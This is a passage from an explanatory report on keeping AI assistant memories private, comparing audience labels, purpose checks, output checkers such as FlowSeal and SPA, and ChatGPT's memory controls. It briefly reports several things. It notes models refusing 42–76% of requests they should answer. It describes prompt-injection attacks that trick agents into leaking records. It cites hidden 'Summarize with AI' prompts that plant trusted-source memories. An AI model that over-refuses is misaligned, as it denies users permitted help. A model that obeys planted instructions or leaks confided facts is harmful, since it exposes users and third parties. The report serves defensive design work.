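This caution can also withhold items that people are entitled to see. In *Audience-Bound Persistent Memory*, published a month later, Liu tested several policies for handling missing, outdated, forged and otherwise faulty evidence of identity. Carrying on despite the faulty evidence exposed forbidden items in 11 of 13 opportunities, but withheld only one of the 43 items that people were entitled to see. Falling back to public items exposed nothing and withheld 15 of the 43. Treating doubtful items as the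 owner's alone until the evidence was sorted out withheld 11, and postponing the labels until then withheld 27. The tests were small and artificial, but they suggest that developers should put effort into identifying people correctly.

The assistant's refusals can also reveal information. If Ana asks about Ben's job and the assistant replies that it isn't allowed to say, she learns that it is withholding something. In Liu's system, a direct lookup therefore returns the same "not found" response whether an entry is missing or off limits. The system also withholds a graph store's summaries of a person from everyone except the owner, because a summary may mix facts from several audiences without recording which audience each fact came from.

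### What the two evaluations measured

The August evaluation used 79 invented scenarios, including private chats, group chats, planted content and conflicting evidence about who was present. No forbidden fact entered a prompt, which Liu says is guaranteed by construction because the rule compares two sets and doesn't depend on how a model behaves. The system also failed closed in all 16 tests of that behavior. The unprotected systems in the comparison included the forbidden facts by definition, so the evaluation checked that the software followed the rule but couldn't show how often an ordinary system would leak.

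In the much larger September evaluation, Liu generated 10,000 histories of conversations among several people and built the rule into two different stores. The stores assembled 200,000 prompts, none of which contained a forbidden item. A search that ranked items only by relevance put forbidden items into 82,266 of its 100,000 prompts, or 82%.

The second zero also follows from the rule, as long as the software identifies people correctly and every route from memory to the prompt passes through the check. Testing was still worthwhile because programmers make mistakes. Liu deliberately introduced faults, such as reversing the subset test, and the tests caught 71 of the broken versions. The 82% was measured, but on histories designed to contain tempting facts about other people, so it doesn't estimate how often this happens in practice.

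The recall results are more informative because the rule doesn't guarantee them. Recall@5 is the share of the needed evidence that appears among the first five items retrieved. It was 0.972 with the audience rule, 0.740 with a separate memory for each conversation, and 0.674 with a search that ignored audiences. On questions about facts that had changed over time, adding eight distracting facts about other people lowered recall from 0.974 to 0.616 for the search that ignored audiences. Recall with the audience rule stayed at 0.974 because the rule excluded those distractors from the candidates. A privacy check can therefore improve answers when forbidden items would otherwise crowd out the right ones.

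The experiment doesn't show that checking before the search is better than checking straight after it. Retrieving 20 items and then removing the forbidden ones produced the same recall, because eight distractors could not fill all 20 places, though hundreds of similar facts about Maya's friends might. Every method also had the same recall on three existing collections of conversations, because those collections contained no competing facts from other audiences.

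Liu also expected the rule to prevent answers that confuse one person with another. The unrestricted search produced seven such answers out of 9,984 judged, and neither protected store produced any. Seven errors were too few for the planned statistical test to confirm a difference.

### Two requests that the rule lets through

When Maya is alone with her assistant, V(C) = {Maya}. She belongs to every audience, so the rule allows the assistant to use her entire memory. It could bring up her treatment when she asks for help planning a dinner. Liu sets this problem aside because it concerns what is appropriate among people who may all see the fact.

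The letter to the landlord is a more serious gap. Maya is again the only viewer when she asks for it, so the lithium passes the check. The landlord will read the result but isn't present in the conversation. A developer can close this gap by counting the recipients of anything the agent sends. If R(C) is the set of those recipients, the rule becomes

V(C) ∪ R(C) ⊆ Aud(m)

The set {Maya, landlord} isn't contained in {Maya}, so the software excludes the lithium.

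This version would also exclude many other memories. Maya probably told the assistant about her rent when they were alone, so that memory also has the audience {Maya}. The assistant could still write about the late rent if she mentions it in her request, since the request isn't a stored memory. But it couldn't add the date of her last payment from an earlier chat until she approved. A strict recipient rule therefore needs a way for Maya to release ordinary details without reviewing each one.

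The recipients may also be unknown when the agent reads its memory. If Maya says "sort out my rent", the agent might look up her finances and only then decide to write to the landlord. The software then has to start again with a narrower prompt or inspect the letter before it goes out. Recipients also include the companies behind the agent's tools. An agent that searches the web for "late rent bipolar disorder hardship letter" discloses a diagnosis to the company that runs the search engine before it starts writing the letter.

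### Judging whether a memory suits the task

The software can keep Maya's treatment out of the dinner plan only if it considers what she is asking for. One simple approach is to change how the prompt presents the memories. In *Mitigating Over-Personalization in LLMs via Structured Memory*, Hannoon, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had a language model sort memories under headings such as health, finance and housing, instead of leaving them in the usual unsorted list. In their best version, the model could also invent new headings. The model that wrote the answer still received all the memories.

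They tested seven models on PersistBench. With the plain list, memories from one part of life intruded on another in 56.2% of the relevant tests. The best version reduced this by an average of 8.8 percentage points, to about 47%, which is a good result for a change of layout but still a high rate. It also reduced failures to use a helpful memory from 23.3% to 20.7%. The method worked least well for memories that belonged under several headings, as a memory about Maya's rent might if she fell behind because she was ill.

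Filtering by similarity removed more intrusions but caused far more failures to use helpful memories. When Hannoon and colleagues kept only memories whose meaning was close enough to the request, intrusions fell to 24.4%, but those failures rose to 71.3%. A question about a sore knee doesn't resemble a note about lithium, so this filter could easily remove the fact that makes ibuprofen risky.

In *What to Admit and How to Present*, Chang Liu and Ding (2026) instead judge each memory against the request. For example, a note that a user has owned bitcoin since 2013 helps answer "How do I buy bitcoin?", because the user needs less introduction. It doesn't show that bitcoin is a good answer to "What should I invest in?", and it is irrelevant to a CV.

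In a method called *situated adjudication*, a language model receives the request and all the retrieved memories in a single call. The model identifies whom or what the answer is about and what sort of task it is, then describes each memory, for example as a current preference or an unverified belief. Fixed code, rather than the model, then uses these descriptions to decide what to do with the memories, and leaves rejected material out of the prompt.

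One version evaluates whole memory entries, while the other splits them into parts first. For example, it splits "I prefer brand A because its battery lasts longest" into a preference and a claim about batteries. Liu and Ding compared both versions with a filter that uses only relevance, on four tasks of 300 questions each. The table shows the percentage of failures.

| Failure | All retrieved memories | Relevance filter | Whole entries judged | Split entries judged |
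|---|---|---|---|---|
| A preference distorts a factual answer | 45.2 | 45.5 | 23.7 | 20.4 |
| A preference intrudes where it doesn't apply | 33.3 | 22.7 | 27.0 | 25.3 |
| A memory overrides contrary evidence | 91.7 | 85.7 | 85.0 | 84.0 |
| The answer ignores a useful preference | 14.7 | 22.7 | 22.3 | 20.0 |
| All four tasks | 46.2 | 44.1 | 39.5 | 37.4 |

The relevance filter did not reduce failures on factual questions, because the preferences that distort an answer are usually relevant to its topic. Adjudication roughly halved those failures, but both versions also made the assistant ignore useful preferences more often. Liu and Ding had set a target in advance for the version that splits entries. It had to reduce failures by at least 10 percentage points overall, without lowering accuracy on any task by more than three points. It missed both parts of the target, reducing failures by 8.8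 points and lowering accuracy on personalised tasks by six.

They also found less benefit from layout than Hannoon and colleagues did. Grouping memories by subject, without judging them, made no statistically significant difference, but the test used a single model with a lower rate of intrusions to begin with, so it could have missed a modest effect. In another experiment, they kept the memories in the prompt with notes on how far each should influence the answer, and 42.5% of the answers failed. Removing the low-scoring memories and changing nothing else reduced this to 25.0%. Excluding a memory seems more effective than telling the model how much weight to give it.

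The method did poorly in a separate test that resembles Maya's case. The test used 180 pairs of requests in which a change in the situation altered whether the assistant should use a memory. A question about painkillers and a letter about rent differ in this way. With one model, the method handled both requests correctly in 35.6% of pairs, compared with 32.8% for selection by relevance and 31.1% with no selection, and neither difference was statistically significant. The adjudicating model rejected only 8% of the material it should have restricted and labelled 56% of it as supporting context. A check that relies on a model's judgment therefore shouldn't be the only protection for the information about Maya's lithium.

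### Rules set by the user

A general judgement also can't reveal that Maya discusses her health with Ana but never her debts. *EP-Mem* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lets users set rules for cases like this. Each contact has a trust level. Level 0 is for the user alone, and higher numbers are for people the user trusts less. Contacts at the same level can belong to different domains, such as private life and work. Each category of information also has a level, and a fact that matches no category is available only to the user. Exceptions can give or deny a particular person access to a particular fact, and a prohibition overrides a permission.

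Maya could place Ana at level 1 and her landlord at level 3, then share information about her health only with level 1. A language model sorts events into categories while the system builds its memory. When the assistant answers someone, the system applies the rules to the relevant events and rewrites the account for that person, leaving out or blurring what they aren't allowed to know.

Sun and colleagues tested this on ten invented lives, each covering seven to 18 months. On 50 questions about who may learn something, the share of fully correct answers rose from 22% to 68%. In another test with 94 answers to different people, the share that revealed a forbidden fact fell from 73.8% to 18.0%. Without the rewriting step, it fell only to 49.3%. A language model's rating of whether the answers told people enough fell from 4.56 to 4.38. The researchers supplied the right conversations by hand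 in these tests, so a real system would also make retrieval errors.

The loss of usefulness was clearer on CIMemories, a benchmark that tests whether assistants share only what a task requires. Filtering alone had a violation rate of 31.8% but supplied 35.7% of the necessary information. The full EP-Mem system supplied 59.2% but had a violation rate of 46.5%. Prompts that only asked for discretion had violation rates of at least 99%.

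EP-Mem protects Ben less because it lets only the user define relationships, so Maya's settings largely determine who hears his news. The system can add a prohibition if someone explicitly asked for confidentiality, but Ben only implied it by choosing a private chat. The audience rule protects him without relying on Maya's settings or his wording. EP-Mem also controls only what other people learn, so it doesn't help with the dinner plan, which only Maya will read.

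A developer could try to avoid these checks by putting the user's rules in the prompt. Kim, Yang and Jung (2026) tested that approach in *Personalized Privacy Control in LLMs via Attention Head Intervention* with P3Bench, a benchmark of requests for fields in a user's profile. Each prompt listed the fields the model could disclose and those it had to withhold. For example, one policy allowed health details but not hobbies.

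In cases where a field was appropriate to the task but the user had forbidden it, adding the user's policy left Qwen2.5-7B's behaviour unchanged 51.25% of the time and Gemma3-4B's 74.28% of the time. These aren't leak rates, because they include cases where the model was already refusing without the policy. Across the four policies, Qwen2.5-7B disclosed 2% to 7% of what it should have withheld, but refused 42% to 76% of the requests it should have answered. Gemma3-4B disclosed 35% to 41% of what it should have withheld.

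Kim and colleagues improved compliance in most settings by adjusting selected parts of the models while they answered, which requires access to the models' internals. They tested only three small models, all much weaker than current assistants, so the percentages probably don't apply to those assistants. But the policies were plain lists of permitted and forbidden fields, which ordinary software can check without error, so there is little reason to leave that check to a model of any size.

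### Checking what leaves the agent

None of these filters helps if the lithium is already mentioned in the conversation when Maya asks for the letter. A check on the output can still catch it, and by then the recipient is known. *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (Shim, Karim and colleagues, 2026) presents such a check, FlowSeal, for agents that outsiders try to trick into revealing private records.

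Each sensitive record has a label naming its owner and the people authorised to receive it. Code outside the model intercepts every tool call and tracks which records the agent has read. If the agent then writes to someone whom the owner has neither approved nor blocked, the code calls a separate language model, the content checker. This model receives the protected records and the proposed text, but not the conversation, so an outsider's persuasive story is unlikely to influence it. It outputs only "safe" or "blocked". The agent can then ask the record's owner for permission.

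For Maya's letter, the checker would compare the draft with the record of her lithium and should block a sentence such as "my treatment has made it hard to work". If the agent tried to send Ben's news to Ana, the request for permission would go to Ben, provided the label named him as the owner.

FlowSeal leaked between 0% and 3.3% of the sensitive items in tests with eight kinds of attack. When the attacker disguised a request as joint work on a shared document, the leak rate was 0.5%, compared with 52.2% for a defence that relied on a detailed prompt. Shim and colleagues prove that protected information can't reach an unauthorised recipient unless the content checker makes a mistake. When they replaced the checker with a rule that approved everything, the leak rate in the shared-document attack rose to 24.9%. With a rule that blocked everything, the agent completed none of the harmless tasks.

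With the checker working, the agent completed 72.4% of harmless tasks, close to the 75.9% completed with the most useful prompt-based defence. But when the owner was willing to share, only 32.7% of authorised disclosures went through, compared with 61% to 86% for the other defences tested, mainly because the agent asked for consent less often. If Maya wanted her landlord to know about her illness, the agent might well send a letter that left it out. FlowSeal also increased the running time by 37% and raised the cost of a run from about 9 to 11 cents.

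*SPA* checks the whole plan before the agent does anything. The planning model sees descriptions of stored results but not their contents, and writes out every step in a restricted language. Code then follows the labels through the plan. It allows information to move from a source s to a destination d only if

C(s) ⊑ C(d) and I(d) ⊑ I(s)

Here C is a level of confidentiality and I is a level of trustworthiness. The destination must be cleared for information at least as confidential as the source, and the source must be at least as trustworthy as the destination requires. The screen and each tool count as destinations. If a plan retrieves the memory about Maya's lithium and passes it to an email tool that isn't cleared for health facts, the code rejects the plan before the agent reads the memory. If the destination is the screen, the code blanks out the forbidden part and shows the rest.

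This approach deals with recipients that become known too late, because the plan has to name its tools in advance. But it clears tools rather than individual recipients. An email tool cleared to send health facts to Maya's doctor is also allowed to send them to her landlord, unless the developer treats each recipient as a separate destination.

SPA's evaluation tested attacks that hide instructions in outside material, not inappropriate sharing. Adding label checks to the same design lowered the attack success rate from 0.4% to 0.0% in tests with single requests and from 0.3% to 0.2% in tests with linked requests. The share of tasks completed also fell, from 53.0% to 29.0% and from 62.5% to 35.3%. Most of this drop came from the rule on trustworthiness, which stops an agent from acting on outside data such as an invoice. The drop might be much smaller in a memory system that used only the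 confidentiality rule, but the evaluation didn't test that.

### A combined procedure

The audience rule is reliable but ignores purpose, and the judged checks, which do consider it, make many mistakes. It therefore makes sense to use fixed code wherever possible, use a model for what remains, and ask questions only about facts that are about to reach someone new.

1. The platform identifies the current viewers and any recipients named in the request. If it can't identify someone, it admits only public memories.
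2. Before the search, code removes every item whose audience doesn't include all the viewers. No model can override this.
3. If the agent is writing to someone else, code also removes sensitive items whose audience doesn't include that person. Ordinary details about the user can stay for now, because the user will see the draft.
4. After the search, code applies the purposes and prohibitions recorded with each item. A separate model describes the unclear cases, including whether the request continues an earlier task, and code decides what to admit. If only the user will see the answer and leaving the fact out could be dangerous, doubtful items go in. Otherwise they stay out.
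5. Before anything leaves the agent, code compares the actual recipients with the labels of everything the model has read, including earlier messages. If some of it was off limits to them, an isolated checker compares it with the draft.
6. If the draft reveals such a fact, the software removes it or asks the person entitled to release it. The question shows the exact sentence and names the recipient.

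| Request | Audience check | Purpose check | Question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maya asks what to take for her knee | Admits the lithium | Admits it, as a matter of medicine safety | None |
| Maya, alone, plans a dinner | Admits the lithium and Ben's news | Excludes both | None |
| Maya asks for a letter to her landlord | Excludes the lithium once the landlord counts as a recipient | Keeps the details about rent | Maya approves the draft, and any sentence about her health if she asks for one |
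| Ana asks the group about the autumn | Excludes the lithium and Ben's news | Considers only what remains | None |

None of the evaluations above tested this combination, and every extra filter may remove something useful. The dinner plan is the least certain of the four, because only the judged check keeps Maya's treatment out of the answer. A mistake there would annoy her but reveal nothing new to anyone, so tolerating some of these errors is better than asking her about each memory. In Yan's experiment, people who were often asked for permission usually gave it, even when the agent was overreaching. Maya is more likely to read a question carefully if the assistant rarely asks one and shows her the sentence it is about to send her landlord.

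## What current memory products and frameworks can enforce

Checks on audience and purpose work only if the memory store records both. Maya can't add those fields to a commercial assistant, so she depends on what its maker has built. Six questions show how much of a fact's sharing context a system can enforce:

- Does it keep a link from each memory to the source conversation?
- Does it record the audience?
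- Does it record the purpose?
- Can it filter on any of these when it retrieves memories?
- Do the labels survive summarising?
- Do they survive export to another assistant?

Several products and developer tools separate memories with *walls*, which divide a store into compartments such as projects, accounts or namespaces (named sections of a store). The alternative is a *label* on each fact. Let w(m) be the compartment that holds memory m, and w(q) the compartment in which the user makes request q. A strict wall lets the assistant use m only if

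w(m) = w(q)

A purpose label instead limits what the assistant may use m for, wherever the user makes the request.

Separating memory by project is easier to enforce than restricting it by the purpose of a request, because software always has a record of which project a chat belongs to but may have to infer the purpose. But project separation treats all requests within a project alike. If Maya asks about her knee and her rent in one chat, a system that relies on it can't use the memory that she takes lithium for the first question and withhold it for the second.

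### What ChatGPT keeps

In 2024, the first year of ChatGPT's memory feature, memories weren't "linked to specific conversations", according to OpenAI's *Memory and new controls for ChatGPT*. That had partly changed by May 2026, when Axios' *OpenAI makes default ChatGPT more personal* reported a new control that shows users some of the material behind a personalised answer. OpenAI's current help page, *Memory in ChatGPT*, describes a Sources panel that can list past chats, saved memories, files and connected emails. Users can open a source, delete it or mark it as irrelevant, depending on its type. OpenAI warns that the panel may not show everything that shaped an answer.

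The panel shows the source of a remembered detail only after ChatGPT has used it in an answer. OpenAI leaves the panel out when a user shares a conversation through a link, so the recipient doesn't learn which private chat the detail came from, but the detail is still in the shared text.

OpenAI's documentation describes no field for a memory's audience or for the purpose of the original remark. OpenAI does separate some purposes, but only at the level of the whole account. People with personal accounts can stop OpenAI from training models on their chats and memories without turning memory off. Turning memory off doesn't stop the company from using limited context for safety in rare, high-risk situations.

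The closest users can come to setting a rule for a single fact is to write an instruction in ordinary language. OpenAI's *Dreaming*, a June 2026 post about a new version of memory, describes a summary page where users can correct what ChatGPT remembers and tell it which topics to bring up and when. Maya could write, "Use my medication only to check other medicines." But OpenAI doesn't document any software outside the model that would enforce her instruction. OpenAI also offers a "Don't mention this again" option, but says only that it reduces future references to a fact, not that it prevents them.

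OpenAI's *Dreaming* is a background process that reads many conversations and keeps rewriting what ChatGPT remembers. Once a trip is over, for example, it changes "You're going to Singapore in July" to "You went to Singapore in July 2026". OpenAI judges the result by whether ChatGPT carries useful information forward, follows the user's preferences and stays up to date. A system could do well on all three and still mention Maya's lithium to her landlord, unless she had told it not to. OpenAI doesn't document whether the rewriting preserves the terms on which the user shared the information.

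ChatGPT may also use remembered details when it writes web search queries. OpenAI's examples are harmless, such as adding a location or a diet to a restaurant search, but OpenAI documents no rule that would keep a health fact out of the query.

### What walls cost Maya

ChatGPT users can limit how information moves between chats in three ways. With *project-only memory*, chats inside a project and chats outside it can't draw on each other. A *locked chat* can use ordinary memory, but regular chats can't draw on new messages in it. A *temporary chat* creates no memories, and the user decides at the start whether it can use existing ones.

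The table applies these rules to Maya's remark about lithium. It assumes that memory is on and that no copy of the remark exists elsewhere. "Yes" means that ChatGPT may use the remark if it selects the remark as relevant.

| Where Maya mentioned lithium | Where she asks about her knee | May ChatGPT use the remark? |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | Ordinary chat | Yes |
| Ordinary chat | Project with project-only memory | No |
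| Project with project-only memory | Another chat in that project | Yes |
| Project with project-only memory | Ordinary chat | No |
| Ordinary chat | Locked chat | Yes |
| Locked chat | Ordinary chat | No |
| Ordinary chat | Temporary chat that uses memory | Yes |
| Temporary chat | Any other chat | No |

Every answer would be the same if she asked for the letter to her landlord instead. In the first row, ChatGPT can both warn her about ibuprofen and mention the lithium in the letter, while in the second row it can do neither.

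The mistake in the second row is easy to make. Suppose Maya keeps a project with its own memory for her running and asks about her sore knee there. TechRadar's *ChatGPT Project-only memory is live* explains that memories saved outside such a project have no effect inside it. ChatGPT could then suggest ibuprofen without a warning, even though the separation between memories worked as designed.

She could put her medicines in a health project instead and write the letter in an ordinary chat. This keeps the landlord from learning about the lithium, but she has to sort the requests herself, and she gets the warning only if she remembers to ask every question about painkillers in the health project. She also has to plan ahead, because OpenAI says users choose project-only memory when they create a project. With a label that allowed the lithium to be used only for medicine safety, the software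 would handle both requests correctly from anywhere in the account, provided it recognised what each request was for.

Keeping each agent's memories private can make personalization much worse. In *Kernel-Managed Shared Memory for System-Wide Personalization*, Lum and Zhang (2026) tested a system of three agents. The first learned a user's lasting preferences, the second learned about the current task, and the third answered vague questions such as "What should I focus on next?" When the first two shared what they had learned, a language model rated the third agent's use of the user's profile at 4.69 out of 5, with GPT-4o as the assistant. In a comparison system that kept each agent's memories private, the score was 1.05.

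The comparison system used Mem0, a popular memory framework. Lum and Zhang attribute the gap to their own system's better handling of user identity and the order in which memories arrive. But an agent that can't read what the other agents have learned would score badly anyway, so the result is better evidence of how much separating agents' memories hurts performance than of Mem0's quality.

Lum and Zhang label each fact with the agent that wrote the memory and a mark of "private" or "shared". Software outside the agents treats a missing or malformed mark as private. In 450 trials with everything marked private, no memory reached another agent. But these two values don't let Maya share a fact with only some of her agents. If she marks the fact about lithium as shared, it reaches both the agent that buys painkillers and the agent that writes to her landlord, and if she marks it as private,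 it reaches neither.

OpenAI is stricter with hospitals and other regulated customers. It disables the newer memory by default in ChatGPT for Healthcare, its version for these organisations. Administrators can turn it on, but it falls outside the *business associate agreement*, the contract in which a supplier promises to protect patient data under HIPAA, the main US health privacy law. OpenAI therefore tells these customers not to enter patient information when they use the feature. Consumers usually don't have such a contract at all. The Center for Democracy & Technology, an American digital rights group, points out in its *January U.S. Newsletter* that HIPAA typically doesn't cover the AI health tools that companies were introducing at the time. A health compartment in a consumer product may therefore keep Maya's facts apart without giving them the legal protection of a medical record.

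### What ChatGPT stored about its users

People can restrict where an assistant uses a fact only if they know that it is storing the fact. Dash and colleagues analysed 2,050 ChatGPT memory entries and found that ChatGPT had created 96% of them without an explicit request. Of the 80 people who donated data, 65 had any entries, and 35% of those 65 had health information in memory. That is about 23 people, or 29% of all 80.

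Roughly 92 of the entries ChatGPT kept, or 4.5% of the total, concerned health. They made up 61% of the entries containing data in the GDPR's specially protected categories, which were about 7% of the total. A user's memory can therefore contain many harmless preferences and one line about a diagnosis. CJR's *Your Chatbot’s Memory of You Can Shape the Information You See* (2026) gives a figure of 28% for sensitive data, but that is the share of entries with personal data of any kind, including names.

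The legal categories also miss psychological information, which Dash and colleagues found in 52% of the entries. Most of it was about what people wanted. One entry recorded a user's fear of failure, particularly about major career decisions. Although 84% of entries were directly grounded in what the user had said, an accurate entry like this one could still harm the user if it shaped a job application.

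The researchers could trace each saved memory to its source because the participants had used their right under the GDPR to obtain copies of their data. In those copies, every saved memory appeared as a software command inside a conversation, and a field in the record linked the command to the message that had triggered it. So saved memories, at least, were linked to their source conversations, even though OpenAI had described them as unlinked. The link may be harder to recover for a memory that dreaming has put together from dozens of chats.

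Dash and colleagues also built Attribution Shield, a tool that warns people when a question may reveal something about them and suggests a more neutral wording. More than 94% of the reworded questions prevented the system from attributing the sensitive information to the user, while keeping roughly the same meaning. For Maya, the tool might turn "I take lithium" into a general question about lithium and a cold remedy. She would get her answer, and the assistant would have no record of her taking lithium that could end up in the landlord's letter. But it also couldn't use that information to warn her when she hurts her knee.

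All participants had at least 100 conversations over at least 90 days, so occasional users probably have fewer entries. The study also predates the 2026 version of dreaming, which OpenAI designed to pick up facts without being asked, so the 96% figure is no longer a useful measure.

### For and against pooling

Companies defend broad memory by arguing that people can't predict which remark will matter later. Christina Wadsworth Kaplan, who leads personalisation at OpenAI, told Axios in *ChatGPT keeps having more memories of you* (2025) that the first version worked like a notebook and that the company had since made memory more automatic. Her example is a user who talks about training for a marathon and should get help with it in other conversations. OpenAI gives the example of an underwater photographer who asks which flash equipment to buy. Without memory, ChatGPT only explains the compatibility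 rules, but with memory it recommends a product that fits the photographer's camera.

The warning about ibuprofen is a higher-stakes example of the same argument. It is a strong reason to let an assistant use information from one topic in another, but it doesn't show that every fact should be available for every task.

The companies also stress the controls they offer. CJR counted five uses of "You're in control" in OpenAI's documentation on memory. Users can read a summary of what ChatGPT remembers, correct it, delete parts of it or turn memory off. But to remove a saved memory completely, they have to delete both the memory and the chat it came from, then look for copies in the summary, archived chats, files and connected apps. According to CJR, Miranda Bogen of CDT found in July 2025 that chatbots sometimes deleted memories on request and at other times brought deleted ones back.

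The best-known argument against pooling is Joshi and Bogen's *What AI “remembers” about you is privacy’s next frontier* (MIT Technology Review, January 2026). They point out that people use one agent for an email to the boss, medical advice, a gift budget and a quarrel with a friend. Most agents, they argue, collapse information once separated by context, purpose or permissions into "single, unstructured repositories". When the agent connects to outside apps or other agents to carry out a task, the information can end up in shared pools. A breach could expose "the entire mosaic of people's lives" instead of a few isolated facts.

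The description fits ChatGPT's default settings, which let it draw on past chats, files and connected email together. It also fits Personal Intelligence, the Gemini feature Google announced that month, which uses a person's Gmail, photos, and search and YouTube histories. An inbox also contains information from other people, so if Ben had told Maya about his job by email, his news could reach an assistant he had never spoken to.

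Joshi and Bogen warn that the technology allows seepage, but they don't count incidents. In the store they describe, being "unstructured" matters more than being "single". Liu keeps everything in one store and still confines each fact to its original audience by labeling every item. Joshi and Bogen's argument also seems to imply that separate stores would be safer, but with separate stores Maya would not get the ibuprofen warning. Separate stores are still better protection against a hacker who gets around the software that reads the labels.

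Pooling without source labels also makes manipulation easier. CJR describes Microsoft research that found more than 50 hidden prompts from 31 companies behind "Summarize with AI" buttons. The prompts told assistants to remember a company as a trusted source or to recommend its products first. If the store doesn't record that such a line came from a web page, the line looks like Maya's own preference.

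### Dots and Muse

OpenAI launched Dots, its always-on personal agents, in September 2026. Each Dot has its own cloud computer and works in the apps the user connects, according to OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026). Keverenge (2026) reports in *OpenAI's answer to Meta Muse is a cute AI agent* that users can reach the same agent through ChatGPT, Slack or Microsoft Teams, and that it carries context between them. A remark in a private chat can have a very different audience from a request in a workplace tool.

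The restrictions on a Dot mostly control its access to other tools, and little separates the information inside it. Voorhees (2026) found in *OpenAI's Dots* that a new Dot starts without access to other tools and asks for permission as tasks require them. Each user could have only one Dot at launch, so work and personal matters shared a single thread. Voorhees got around this by moving bigger projects into separate threads, and OpenAI said it planned to allow several Dots per person.

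Like the clearances in *SPA*, these permissions apply to a whole tool rather than to each recipient. A Dot also asks for approval before sensitive actions, which could give Maya a chance to read the letter. OpenAI runs a separate check before the Dot acts, but it's unclear whether that check considers the terms on which Maya first shared a fact.

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, promoted the rival agent Muse as built for privacy and security from the start. At the launch of Dots, OpenAI hinted that Muse protects people's data poorly, according to Le Fil IA's *Les créateurs d'agents IA promettent de protéger la vie privée* (2026), a summary of an article in The Verge. Readers can't answer any of the six questions from either company's statement.

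Meta's policy for its older chatbot, Meta AI, is more specific. Axios' *What happens to the secrets you share with AI* reports that Meta may use conversations to personalise content and adverts, but that the company says it excludes topics such as health, politics and religion from advertising. This is a purpose rule based on topic. It should keep lithium out of Maya's adverts, but it doesn't restrict what an agent writes to her landlord.

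### Frameworks for developers

Developers who build their own assistants can use a ready-made memory framework. According to Liu, four of these frameworks (Mem0, Zep, Letta and LangChain's memory tools) divide memory by user, agent, session or namespace. Some can also tag each memory with a user and retrieve only that user's memories.

A user tag doesn't keep Ben's news private, because what he told Maya's assistant in private and what he said in the group chat both carry the tag "Ben". Software that fetches Ben's memories for the group therefore gets the secret too. A developer could instead create one namespace for each set of people who talk together. If Maya has n contacts, there could be up to 2ⁿ namespaces (1,024 for ten contacts), and a chat with Ben alone would have to search the half that include him. There would be far fewer in practice, since only groups that have actually talked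 would need one. But the developer would still have to write the code that selects the right namespaces, which amounts to building the audience rule by hand.

Developers can also add labels on top of an existing framework. Lum and Zhang's system stores its labelled memories in Mem0 and enforces the labels in a separate layer. A developer willing to build the labels and their enforcement can therefore use a framework that has no field for the audience.

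*Collaborative Memory*, a 2025 research design by Rezazadeh and colleagues, records where each item in a shared store came from and filters the store before assembling a prompt. It represents permissions as a graph that links agents to the resources they may use. According to Liu, the system treats this graph as correct, so somebody has to enter the fact that Ben's news is off limits to Ana. Lum and Zhang describe MemOS, another design, as treating memory as a resource for an operating system to schedule. This helps manage memory but doesn't determine who may see what.

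OpenClaw and Hermes are agents that people run on computers they control. Both keep one global memory and use a list of approved contacts to decide who may talk to the agent. Once Maya adds Ana to the list, the agent answers Ana from the same memory that holds Ben's news. Running the agent on your own computer also doesn't guarantee that the memories stay there, since most deployed memory systems send personal information to outside models for tasks such as summarising and filtering.

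The papers by Liu and by Lum and Zhang describe these frameworks only briefly, to contrast them with their own designs, so the framework rows below are less certain than the ChatGPT rows. "Not documented" means OpenAI's descriptions of memory don't cover the point. "Unclear" means the accounts above don't answer the question, though the maker may well have an answer.

| System | Source conversation | Audience | Purpose | Filter at retrieval | Labels survive summarising | Labels survive export |
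|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, saved memories | Yes, in the data Dash and colleagues studied | Not documented | Not documented | By project or type of chat | Not documented | Source link only, in users' copies of their data |
| ChatGPT, chat history | Partly, through the Sources panel | Not documented | Not documented | By project or type of chat | Not documented | Not documented |
| Dots | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear; users control access app by app | Unclear | Unclear |
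| Claude, Gemini, Muse | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |
| Mem0, Zep, Letta, LangChain | Unclear | No | Unclear | By user, agent, session or namespace | Unclear | Unclear |
| MemOS | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |
| Collaborative Memory | Records provenance | Through a permission graph | Unclear | Yes, by permission | Unclear | Unclear |
| OpenClaw, Hermes | Unclear | No | Unclear | No, only a list of who may talk to the agent | Unclear | Unclear |
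| Lum and Zhang's system | No, only the agent that wrote it | No, only "private" or "shared" between agents | No | Yes, by owner and sharing mark | Unclear | Unclear |

### Moving memories to another assistant

Suppose Maya switches from ChatGPT to a different assistant and wants to transfer her memories. OpenAI lets users ask ChatGPT what it remembers about them, so she could paste its answer into the new assistant. The list might include "Maya takes lithium" and "Ben is leaving his job". To the new assistant, both facts would appear to come from one message that Maya wrote that day.

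Ben has now disappeared as the source of his own news. If the new assistant applies the audience rule, it will still keep the news from Ana, because only Maya was present when she pasted the list. But it will treat the fact as Maya's to release, and may accept her approval when it should ask Ben. An export that kept the sharing context would look more like this:

```
{
  "content": "Ben is leaving his job",
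  "subject": "Ben",
  "said_by": "Ben",
  "audience": ["Maya", "Ben"],
  "stated_terms": "only for Maya",
  "basis": "said",
  "time": "2026-10-08T12:40"
}
```

The new assistant would have to understand these fields and work out which of its contacts is Ben. No common format exists for this. The Global Memory Workshop's *The Future of Personal AI* (2026), the report of a March 2026 meeting at Stanford, describes current memory features as defined by each product and unable to work together. It adds that the platforms best placed to build rich memories also benefit most from keeping them hard to move.

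The workshop proposes instead that each person control one memory store, and that assistants request what they need from it. Every entry would have a time, source, category and confidence level, and the store would keep what users said about themselves separate from what a model inferred. A policy service would check each request, and a second component would select the minimum information the task requires. The user could limit access by purpose and withdraw it later, and a log would record what each agent had read.

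This would work for the fact that Maya takes lithium. The store could release that fact to an assistant that checks medicines and withhold it from one that drafts letters, whichever companies run them. The sharing context wouldn't have to survive export, because the fact would stay in the store with its labels.

But the workshop's own examples involve copying. In one, a boy's family moves to another state, and his parent authorises the new clinic to see only his vaccination record, which the clinic then imports. Withdrawing permission later would stop further requests but wouldn't remove the clinic's copy. The report lists as an open question how a withdrawal should spread through connected services.

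The proposal also gives the user control of everything in the store, and it has no field for a fact's audience. Under those rules, Maya could authorise another service to read Ben's news as easily as facts about herself. A shared format would need to record who confided a fact and who heard it. Even with those fields, exporting the news would share it with a company Ben never considered, so an export tool should leave out other people's confidences unless those people agree.

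Until there is a common format, the importing assistant can apply the default for facts of unknown origin to all unlabeled facts. Under that default, Maya would still get her warning about ibuprofen.

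## Testing whether memory is reused appropriately

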